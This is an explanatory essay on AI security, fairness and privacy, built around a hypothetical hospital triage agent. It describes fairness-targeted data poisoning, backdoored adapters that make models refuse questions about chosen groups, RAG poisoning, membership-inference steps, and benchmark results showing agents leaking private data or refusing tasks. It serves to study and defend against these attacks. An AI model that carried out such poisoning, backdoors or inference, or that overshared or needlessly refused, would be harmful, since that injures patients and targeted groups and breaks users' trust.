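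### Objections to the wide definition

If the hospital agent learned its bias from ordinary records, a threat model includes an asset to protect (each patient's chance of timely care) but no attacker. NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias, and notes that all three can arise without discriminatory intent.

The hospital could use hazard analysis instead, a method from safety engineering that starts with a possible harm and works back to the failures that could cause it. Adversaries can also exploit a predictable bias, as Lin and colleagues warn, even if it began as an accident. Once people know that the agent favours fluent writing, a company could sell patients a service that rewrites their messages, and everyone who didn't pay would move down the queue. Both points justify examining fairness during a security review, but the original bias is still an accident rather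 than an attack.

A term defined too broadly can also become useless for sorting cases. The AI Vulnerability Database defines a vulnerability as "a high-level evidence of an AI failure mode". Tuovinen and Halunen found that its entries include ChatGPT's failure to obey a user's restrictions on wording and a faked video of Ukraine's president. The first has little to do with security, and in the second the AI arguably did not fail. A hospital that counted every misranked message as a security incident would have a similar problem, because its board couldn't tell from the monthly total whether anyone had broken in.

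A supporter of the wide definition could answer that an attacker may find a use for almost any failure. Tuovinen and Halunen partly agree, and are reluctant to call any failure of a general-purpose system irrelevant to security. But they conclude from this that looking for vulnerabilities is not very useful without considering how people use the system. The hospital would therefore have to write down which failures someone could exploit and how, which is more work than adopting a broader definition.

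If governments call fairness a security matter, security bodies may also end up deciding what is fair. The UK institute's partners include a Ministry of Defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. The US centre works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others. These organisations do much of their work in secret, but decisions about which patients should wait longer need public argument and a way for patients to appeal.

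In 2025, though, neither government gave its security agencies authority over fairness. The UK left it to other parts of Kyle's department, and the US did not make it one of its centre's tasks. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that advocates of fairness have at least as much reason to fear neglect as a takeover by security agencies. If the hospital gave all its work on fairness to its security team, it would risk both. It could instead use the team's testing methods and let clinicians and patients define fairness.

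The last difficulty, which also affects the narrow definition, is that some people who attack AI systems may be right to do so. Tuovinen and Halunen describe 3D-printed spectacle frames and stickers that defeat facial recognition. The operator of a surveillance camera would call using them an attack, but a person who isn't hiding a crime could call it a defence of their privacy. They also describe Nightshade, a tool that poisons images so that they damage image-generating models trained on them. Its creators present it as protection for artists whose work AI companies collect even when the artists have opted out.

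A patient could be in the same position. Suppose a woman whose messages are repeatedly ranked near the bottom learns which phrases raise their rank and starts to exaggerate her symptoms. She is deliberately manipulating the agent, so a test of intent would classify her as an attacker, even though the agent treated her unfairly first. If the hospital only blocks her phrases, the agent becomes more secure but is still unfair.

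A threat model can accommodate an attacker with a fair complaint if engineers use it only to record who might act against the system and how. They can't determine by studying the attack whether the attacker is in the wrong, because that is a question about the hospital's policy. This is a good reason to keep fairness separate from security, since the hospital needs to be able to say both that an attack succeeded and that the attacker had a fair complaint.

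### One word for safety and security

In Chinese, engineers normally use one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's school of cyber science, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*), a word familiar from public protection and diplomacy, for security. Zhao opens with the UK institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" because translating both words as *anquan* would hide the change.

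Borrowing from Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. The hospital's bias is easier to classify this way than by intent. An unfair ranking harms patients, so it is a safety problem whatever caused it. If someone poisoned the data, the poisoning is also a security problem, which occurred earlier in the chain of events.

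In Zhao's main example, the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could still bypass the signature check on software updates and change a threshold in the car's perception system. If reviewers see this only as an "*anquan* problem", they may ask whether the makers listed enough hazards and never ask for a threat model or for evidence that the signature check works. The example is hypothetical, and Zhao does not measure how often such confusion occurs.

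Chinese engineers have nevertheless done both kinds of work with one word, *anquan*. China has separate national standards for cybersecurity and for functional safety, which deals with dangerous failures in electronic systems, and *anquan* appears in the titles of both. Zhao suggests only that researchers have to explain the difference each time, not that they are unaware of it. Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection to the proposal and would keep the names of existing laws and standards.

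New terms would not settle where every property belongs. As Zhao notes, the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, but adds that accountability may also be involved. The choice of term also makes no difference to patients, who wait just as long whether the hospital calls a skewed ranking unsafe, insecure or unfair. It mainly affects who investigates and which questions they ask.

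The latest plans from NIST, the US standards agency, show one way to organise AI incidents without a single broad term. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering guidance in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and one for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A hospital that followed this model would need a way to move cases between the two, because staff might treat a skewed ranking as a malfunction for weeks before they found the poisoned records.

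## How can fairness be attacked, and can it be defended?

The hospital has to decide what a fair ranking would look like before it can notice that the agent's is skewed. Most definitions of fairness compare groups of people, and they are easiest to follow with a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the agent flags some messages as urgent, and clinicians later establish which messages really were urgent.

### Three definitions that conflict

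Demographic parity requires the agent to flag the same share of messages from each group. Equal error rates require each group to have the same false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-urgent messages that the agent flags, and the same false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of urgent messages that it misses. Equal predictive value requires each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged messages that are urgent.

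Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that connects these quantities. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group's messages that are truly urgent, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. The agent correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of all messages as urgent. For each of these, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the share of false alarms by the share of non-urgent messages, 1 − *p*, gives the FPR. So if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the agent raises no false alarms.

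Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 for both groups. Group A sends 1,000 messages, of which 500 are urgent. The agent flags 400 of those and 100 non-urgent messages, so its false positive rate is 100/500, or 20%. Group B also sends 1,000 messages, but only 200 are urgent. The agent flags 160 of those and 40 non-urgent messages, so its false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%.

The hospital could instead make both error rates the same for the two groups, for instance an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%. A flag would then be right 89% of the time for group A and 67% of the time for group B. Demographic parity fits triage worst. If the agent flagged 350 messages from each group, it would miss at least 150 urgent ones from A and flag at least 150 non-urgent ones from B.

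Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so both claims could be true. Mathematics cannot determine which claim matters more, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

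A missed emergency is much worse for a patient than a false alarm, so the hospital has good reason to prioritize equal false negative rates and accept differences between groups on other measures. It should write this choice into its policy. Some gap between groups is normal on some measure, so staff can't treat every gap as a sign of tampering.

### Poisoning aimed at fairness

An attacker who wants an unfair agent has a different task from one who wants a useless agent. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote the task as two nested problems:

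maximise *L*(*D*val, θ\*) over *x*, where θ\* minimises the training loss on *D*tr plus (*x*, *y*)

In the inner problem, the victim trains a model with parameters θ\* on the data *D*tr, without knowing that the data now includes a poisoned record with features *x* and label *y*. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses *x* to make the trained model as unfair as possible on clean records, *D*val. The attacker's measure *L* increases when the model denies the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group or grants it to the advantaged group.

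To solve this, the attacker copies a real record, flips the copy's label, and adjusts its features step by step in the direction that increases *L*, keeping them within the range of the real data. The attacker adds these altered copies and leaves the existing records unchanged.

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic datasets of 2,000 samples and on the COMPAS records of 6,167 people. The attacker either had full access to the model and its training data, or had only similar data and practised on a substitute model. Both versions made the models more unfair with a modest loss of accuracy, although the attack with the substitute became erratic and easier to notice once poison exceeded about 20%. A conventional poisoning attack aimed at accuracy had much less effect on fairness. The attack also worked against several types of model it was not designed for, but less well against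 decision trees and random forests.

Overall accuracy can hide such an attack. In the earlier example, a fall of 50 points for a small group lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 points.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, added two methods. Their "anchoring" attack places poisoned records close to real ones from the same group but gives them the opposite label. Against the hospital, an attacker would find urgent messages in halting English and add near-copies marked "not urgent", then add near-copies of fluent, non-urgent messages marked "urgent". Their "influence" attack maximises

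*L*adv = ℓ_acc + λℓ_fairness

where ℓ_acc is the model's prediction error and ℓ_fairness measures how strongly its decisions vary with group membership. By raising λ, the attacker puts more weight on unfairness and less on damaging accuracy.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the influence attack and the anchoring attack on three datasets, covering credit, reoffending and drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack harmed fairness the most. The anchoring attack was faster and less likely to reduce accuracy much, which suits an attacker who wants to profit from biased decisions for a long time.

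These early experiments used small tables of data and simple models, and the attackers often contributed a large share of the records. They show that the attack is possible, but not how easily someone could carry it out against a modern hospital system.

### How a fairness constraint can help the attacker

A developer might try to prevent unfairness by requiring nearly equal error rates across groups during training. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that this requirement can make poisoning more effective.

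Suppose the hospital trains on 10,000 messages, of which only 50 are urgent messages in halting English. An attacker who adds 50 misleading examples of that kind changes 0.5% of the data but half of that category. An ordinary model can get these examples wrong with little effect on its total error. A model with a fairness constraint has to account for them, because its error rate in that category must match its error rate for everyone else. If it can't fit the misleading examples, it can satisfy the constraint by making more errors for the majority.

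In experiments with COMPAS data, the most effective attack put most of its poisoning data in the smallest category, as this reasoning predicts. Chang and colleagues measured, on clean test data, the largest difference between black and white defendants in either error rate. The attacker could only choose genuine records to add, without changing their labels, up to a tenth of the size of the clean data.

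| Model | Gap without an attack | Largest gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Training gap of at most 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Training gap of at most 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| No training gap allowed | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The models with the strictest constraints were among the fairest without an attack and the least fair with one. They still met their constraints on the poisoned training data, so a developer who checked fairness only on that data would have found nothing wrong.

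The experiment assumed a well-informed attacker who knew the clean data, the type of model and the fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues also removed the hardest cases from the data to make the effect of poisoning easier to see. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, but the mechanism applies wherever a rare group gets extra weight in training.

### Language models and retrieval

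The most detailed recent experiment is in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025). Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The attack uses the same kind of training to make a model refuse harmless requests that involve a chosen group. In one set of training examples, the model apologises and declines a question about the target group. In a second set, it answers the same question about a different group, so that it learns to refuse because of the group and not the topic.

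The attacker puts these examples into the training data for an adapter, a small add-on that customises a large model, and uploads the adapter to a public platform for others to use. In the main test, the attacker poisoned 1,200 of 10,000 training examples, and four models refused about 88% to 90% of questions on the targeted topics but only about 2% on other topics. With 2% of examples poisoned, one model still refused 68% of targeted questions. When the attacker narrowed the target to one party's healthcare policy, the refusal rate was 73% with only 0.2% poisoned. The poisoned models scored close to clean models on helpfulness and safety.

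Al Mamun and colleagues then built a medical chatbot on a poisoned adapter and trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. They asked it 100 medical questions from users who said they were South Asian, then repeated the questions with other ethnicities. With 1% poison, the chatbot refused to answer 23% of the questions from South Asian users and very few from the other users. In a test of CV screening, also with 1% poison, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable candidates from Stanford University, but only 2% when the same CVs named a different university.

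The models were small, and each of these two tests used only 100 cases. The users also stated their ethnicity, whereas the hospital agent would more often have to infer a patient's background from names or writing style. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work in that case.

The attacker in that study supplied an adapter, whereas *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who builds the whole model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. Das and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or a whole subject. In more than 1,000 evaluations, the attacks made models speak negatively about a chosen topic more easily than positively. Triggers based on meaning generally produced negative bias more effectively than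 triggers based on specific words.

Attackers can also poison the documents a model consults, without changing the model itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model along with the user's question. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes an attack that plants biased documents, manipulates the search so that the system finds them, and feeds the resulting biased answers back into the process. Another attack, which the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) calls BiasRAG, poisons the component that turns a question into a search, so that certain questions retrieve material linking a group with a stereotype. If the hospital agent consulted a library of triage guidance, one planted document could affect its rankings before the next monthly retraining.

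Some attacks on fairness don't involve stored data. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) found that tiny changes to an input can alter a model's decision more easily for some parts of a population than for others. Two groups might therefore have equal error rates in normal use even though one is much easier to harm this way.

### The defences and what they assume

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, recommends that developers ask about the origin and processing of data in a design review, ideally before deployment. This defence depends on the hospital being able to identify the attacker or keep them out. It should catch a batch of messages from an unknown account. It is harder to apply to instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, which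 *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as difficult to vet. It could also miss an authorised clerk who carries out Chang and colleagues' attack by selecting genuine messages. To detect that, the hospital would need a record of the messages the clerk left out.

Robust training is meant to reduce the effect of poisoned data that gets through. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training or limit their influence during it. Afterwards, they can use a small set of trusted data to find or repair a poisoned model, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. These methods generally assume that poisoned data is rare or looks different from clean data, but Mehrabi and colleagues designed theirs to stay within the range that an anomaly detector accepts.

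Al Mamun and colleagues' attack was also hard to filter out. One method removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, but this poison was easy to learn because the model could already refuse. Removing half the training data this way eliminated only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. Detectors that examine activity inside the model were 98% to 100% accurate on conventional backdoors but only 5% to 13% accurate on this attack. Filtering may also harm patients, because a filter could discard genuine messages in halting English as unusual.

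Das and colleagues tested two defences against a malicious model builder. One retrains the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. The other compares its output with that of a trusted model and replaces suspicious words. Both reduced the bias, but they either made the model noticeably less capable or required a lot of computing. The comparison also requires the hospital to have a second model that the attacker has not touched.

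An audit by group doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, but it does assume that the attacker can't alter the test data and that the auditors know which groups to compare. It would have been very effective against the poisoned medical chatbot. If a system refuses 23% of one group's questions, ten test questions from that group have about a 93% chance of producing at least one refusal (1 − 0.77¹⁰). But auditors who never tested South Asian users would have missed the attack, and if the attacker had chosen a narrow target, auditors who tested the wrong topic might have missed it too.

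Small groups also make subtle attacks hard to detect. With 50 urgent messages a month and a true detection rate of 90%, chance can move the monthly figure by about 8 points either way. A fall of 5 points could therefore go unnoticed for months, and any noise the hospital adds to protect privacy will make it harder to see. The hospital also has to repeat the audit after each retraining. It can't rely on the agent's explanations instead, because a developer can make a biased model give innocuous ones, as Galinkin notes.

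A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a limited amount of poisoned data can't change a result. One way to get one is to divide the training data into 101 separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each poisoned record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 80 models call a message urgent and 21 don't, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned records to reverse the result. The guarantee holds whatever the records contain, as long as the attacker adds fewer than 30.

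This kind of certificate would probably protect small groups least. If there are only 50 urgent messages in halting English, at least 51 of the 101 models will be trained without any. The models' votes on similar messages may be close, in which case a few poisoned records could change the outcome.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents "fairness shields", which check a system's decisions as it makes them and change some of them. The shield intervenes as little as possible while guaranteeing that a fairness measure stays within a set limit over a fixed number of decisions. It works regardless of how the model became biased, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the shield or with the record of who belongs to which group. But a shield that enforced demographic parity in the hospital would produce the errors described earlier, because it guarantees only the fairness measure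 it is given.

### Bias that nobody planted

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, distinguish between flaws that an agent inherits from its language model, including bias, and external threats, such as poisoning. They warn that agents may amplify inherited bias because they act on their own decisions. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that letting a language model retrieve documents can also make its answers less fair, even when the documents are clean.

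The defences differ in how well they deal with the two kinds of bias.

| Defence | Bias planted by an attacker | Bias inherited from data or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Helps if the hospital can trace the source | Can show which groups are missing, but accepts authentic records of unequal care |
| Robust training | Helps if the poison is rare and unusual | Helps little, because the bias is part of the normal pattern |
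| Audit by group | Finds it if the test data are clean | Finds it if the test labels do not share the bias |
| Voting certificate | Limits what a given number of records can change | Does not help, and may certify a biased answer as stable |
| Fairness shield | Limits the gap in decisions | Limits the gap in decisions |
| Fairness constraint in training | Can make the attack worse | Often helps, if the labels are sound |

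The condition about labels is difficult to meet. Suppose that 100 patients from one group had emergencies last year and clinicians recognised only 70 of these emergencies. An agent that learns from the clinicians' replies may flag the same 70. If an audit treats those replies as correct, the agent will appear to have found every emergency, although it missed 30. The hospital would need a separate judgement of urgency, for example from clinicians who review a sample of messages without seeing the original reply or any sign of the patient's background.

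Some repairs for inherited bias give more weight to groups whose records are often mislabelled, and others add expert judgements for cases where the true outcome is unknown. Solans and colleagues mention "antidote" data, which reverses poisoning by adding records that make a model fairer. But several of the repairs that Chang and colleagues reviewed assume that errors are spread evenly across a group or category. An attacker puts errors where they do the most damage, so results based on that assumption don't apply to attacks.

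Because both kinds of bias look the same in the monthly report, the hospital could easily choose the wrong remedy. A fairness constraint may reduce the gap if the cause is old records of unequal care, but it could widen the gap if the cause is poisoned data, as it did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The hospital should check where its recent training data came from and how it was selected before retraining the agent. In the meantime, nurses can read the affected group's messages themselves.

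## What does privacy require beyond keeping data secret?

Confidentiality restricts who may open a record. Privacy also requires limits on what a model trained on the record reveals through its answers, and on what an agent with permission to read the record does with the contents.

### Membership inference

A model usually makes smaller errors on the records it trained on than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this difference to attack models that they could only query from outside. The attack has four steps:

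1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into each of them.
2. The attacker runs records through the shadow models and labels each output "in" or "out", depending on whether that model trained on the record.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. The attacker gives the target model the record of interest and lets the classifier judge the output.

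Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was over 70% accurate.

The attacker must already have the record or something close to it, and learns only that the record was in the training data, but that can be enough to do harm. If the hospital trained a separate model on its HIV clinic's patients, an employer who discovered that an employee's record was in the training data would learn the employee's diagnosis.

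Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to measuring these attacks by average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, but only the first seriously threatens anyone. They therefore measure the true positive rate (the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of other records wrongly identified as training records). One simple attack on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it was most confident had been in the training data.

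Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, allows for the fact that some records are easy to fit whether or not a model has trained on them. The attacker trains some shadow models with the target record and some without it, and notes each model's loss on the record, which measures its error. The attacker then fits a normal curve to each group of losses and computes

Λ = *p*(loss | record in) / *p*(loss | record out)

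Suppose models trained on a certain message have an average loss of 0.5 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and models trained without it average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.55, Λ is about 8, which is good evidence that the message was in the training data. At low false positive rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks.

Language models are harder to attack this way, partly because training shadow models takes so much computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test how well LiRA could work. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under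 normal training conditions, where a model sees each example once, the score stayed below 0.7. When they trained a small model on half the data but went through it twice, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The hospital's monthly retraining may resemble this riskier case, because developers who adapt a model to a few thousand messages often train on each message several times.

The LiRA attack requires the model's loss or confidence, but the hospital's patients see only bookings and replies. A supplier or staff member is therefore better placed to carry it out. Hiding these values helps, although some attacks use only the model's final answer.

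Researchers still disagree about how dangerous these attacks are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated LiRA. The attack's advantage shrinks when developers prevent a model from fitting its training data too closely, and a much larger share of the records it flags are false positives when few of the tested records were in the training data. Repeated runs also identified different records as the most exposed. But attacks keep improving, so a hospital that tests its model only against older attacks would learn little about its exposure to newer ones. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that raises the true positive rate by more than 25% at low false positive rates.

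### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any membership attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A randomised procedure *M*, such as a training method that adds noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for every set *S* of possible results. A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. The δ term is a small extra allowance, usually close to zero. In a common version for neural networks, developers limit how far each example can move the model's parameters in one training step, then add random noise.

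The limit on an attacker follows directly from the definition. Let *D* include the patient's record and *D′* leave it out, and let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With δ near zero, an FPR of 1% and ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, which rules nothing out. Swapping *D* and *D′* and looking at the models that lead to the answer "not a member" gives a companion bound:

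TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ)

This allows 99.3% at ε = 5. The attacker has to obey both bounds, so the lower one counts.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker wrongly identifies 99 people as members. If ε is 1, the attacker correctly identifies at most three members, so nearly all the identifications are wrong. If ε is 5, the guarantee allows 99 correct identifications, so half of them could be right. These are upper limits, and Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that real attacks on language models often fall far below them even without added noise. But a hospital that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε tells its patients very little about how much protection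 it guarantees.

The hospital also has to add up the privacy loss over time. If each monthly retraining has an ε of 1 and a message stays in the training data for a year, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 12, though more careful accounting gives a lower total. A patient who sends ten messages has less protection than a patient who sends one, unless the hospital defines the guarantee per patient. Adding more noise lowers ε but also makes the model less accurate, often most of all for small groups.

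Even a very small ε does not hide facts about a whole population. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that learns a strong link between people's visible features and their genetic risk of a disease. Anyone can then use that link to infer a stranger's risk, even if the model never used the stranger's data. No useful model can prevent all such inferences, because its purpose is to find patterns that hold for new people. A guarantee about training also doesn't cover the records that the agent reads while it works. To book an appointment, the agent needs to know who the patient is and what is wrong, and it may pass that information on.

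### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that privacy means an appropriate flow of information, an idea she called contextual integrity. Each setting in which people share information, such as a consultation or a job interview, has norms about who may pass on what. A disclosure violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which examines how agents disclose data through their tools, describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle (the conditions under which the information may be passed on).

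Suppose the hospital books blood tests through an outside company. A patient writes that her hands have been shaking since her doctor raised her dose of lithium, which she takes for bipolar disorder, and mentions that her husband has moved out. The agent decides she needs a blood test and pastes her message into the notes field of the company's booking form.

| Part of the flow | The patient's message | The agent's booking note |
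|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The agent, for the hospital |
| Recipient | The staff treating her | The booking company's staff |
| Subject | The patient and her husband | The patient and her husband |
| Type of information | Symptoms, diagnosis, medication, home life | Symptoms, diagnosis, medication, home life |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | To reserve a time for a test |

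A confidentiality check could find nothing wrong, because the agent had permission to read the message, the company is an approved supplier, and the connection was encrypted. But *The Claws in Plain Sight* distinguishes permission to read information from permission to send it to a third party's tool. By its standard, a disclosure is appropriate if it suits the recipient and the task needs it. The company needs a name, a phone number and some possible times, but it doesn't need to know about her marriage.

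Leaving out the diagnosis may not be enough to keep it private. If the agent books a "lithium level", the company's staff can work out why the patient needs it. Booking a "ten-minute blood test" would reserve the same slot, and the laboratory could get the details directly from the hospital.

### How often agents disclose too much

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios included a recipient, items the agent had to share and items it had to leave out. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for private information. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update, and it sent her all twelve, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner.

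On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and shared everything it should have in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything it should have in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused to act in 41.9%. Among the scenarios it attempted, it leaked in 32.4%. A hospital that chose an agent by how often it completed bookings could therefore choose one of the worst for privacy.

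*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and travel booking. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on job candidates, and it included an applicant's disclosure of a criminal record from 2017. The manager was entitled to know how the application was going, but not to see the background check. The table gives results for five of the 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools.

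| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model leaked more in one framework than in another, so the hospital would have to test the whole agent and repeat each test several times. Leakage also varied by type of information, averaging 17.1% for the credit card details the agents were supposed to protect and 76.5% for booking details. The agents seem to protect information that looks sensitive on its own. How sensitive information looks is a poor guide for a hospital, because a booking at a cancer clinic can reveal as much as a diagnosis.

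Neither experiment shows how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and they treat their results as a ranking. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a complete account or the source's exact words. They also did not give the agents the privacy rules used to judge them. The scoring seems sound, since a human reviewer agreed with the automatic judge on 92% of a sample of 50 tasks.

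Clear instructions may prevent many of these leaks. When Goel and Gurevych told three of the models to name the recipient and what that person should receive before writing anything, leakage in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the models completed more of their tasks. Using a separate model to remove private details from finished messages worked less well. It reduced leakage, but the model lacked information about what the task required and removed so many necessary details that task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Training can help too. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 artificial examples to train models to reason about what to disclose, which substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without hurting task performance.

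The recipient also affects how much an agent gives away. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, found more leaks in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally fewer in messages to people outside the company. But an outsider may press for more. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies recipients whose interests conflict with the user's and who question the agent for information they can exploit. An insurer's agent might ask whether there is "anything else relevant to scheduling". The hospital shouldn't rely on its own agent's discretion to handle such questions. It could limit the booking tool to a few fixed fields, with no space for notes, so the agent can't send anything else.

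### Consent over many steps

The patient may have agreed to let the hospital arrange her blood test. A conventional consent form is written for one action by one organisation, but the agent might contact several organisations. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting the discussions of 30 experts, give the example of an agent that sends a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant keeps the address even though the user never eats there.

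In the hospital, the agent might send the patient's details to three testing companies before it finds a free slot, leaving all three with her data even though the calendar shows only one appointment. Goel and Gurevych recorded a similar case, in which an agent leaked medical information during a calendar action that then failed. A test that examined only completed tasks would have missed the leak. The hospital could avoid most of this sharing by having the agent ask each company for free times, then send the patient's name only to the one it books.

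Withdrawing consent is harder. Suppose the patient changes her mind after the hospital's agent has passed the request to a company's agent. The hospital can stop its own agent immediately, but the company's agent may continue as if she still agreed, and may already have shared her details with a laboratory. To make a withdrawal effective, the hospital would need a list of everyone who received the data, a way to notify them and contracts that require them to act on the notice. Even then, the company's staff would still know what they had read.

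Asking for permission at every step would not solve the problem either, because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, people learned to click through cookie banners without reading them. They suggest that an agent could learn what a user normally wants and ask only when it is about to do something different, while fixed rules block certain actions regardless of the model's output. For very sensitive decisions, the system could require the user to prove their identity instead of clicking "yes". Nobody has established where the threshold for asking should be. Another problem is that the patient's message contains information about her husband, who never dealt with the hospital.

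### Memory

The longer the hospital keeps the agent's notes about patients, the less they relate to the reason for collecting them. The agent can also combine notes to infer things that patients never told the hospital. Jenkins and colleagues observe that an agent that often reads messages aloud to someone may infer that the person has poor eyesight. Similarly, the hospital agent might conclude from a patient's requests for late appointments and a changed emergency contact that she has left her partner. A list of "sensitive fields" in the database would not include this.

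An attacker who can read the agent's memory could therefore learn things that are not in the medical record. Jenkins and colleagues call memory a security property because of a different danger, tampering. The hospital should limit which tasks can use a note, give notes expiry dates and keep the agent's inferences separate from what patients said. It could also process the notes on its own computers, so that fewer outside companies hold them.

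Deletion is difficult because the effects of one note can spread beyond the original record. If a patient asks the hospital to remove the note about her partner, staff may also have to find summaries the agent wrote from it and later decisions that used it. If the note was used in a monthly retraining, erasing the original doesn't remove its effect on the model, and membership inference might still reveal that the note was in the training data.

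### Should contextual integrity be revised or replaced?
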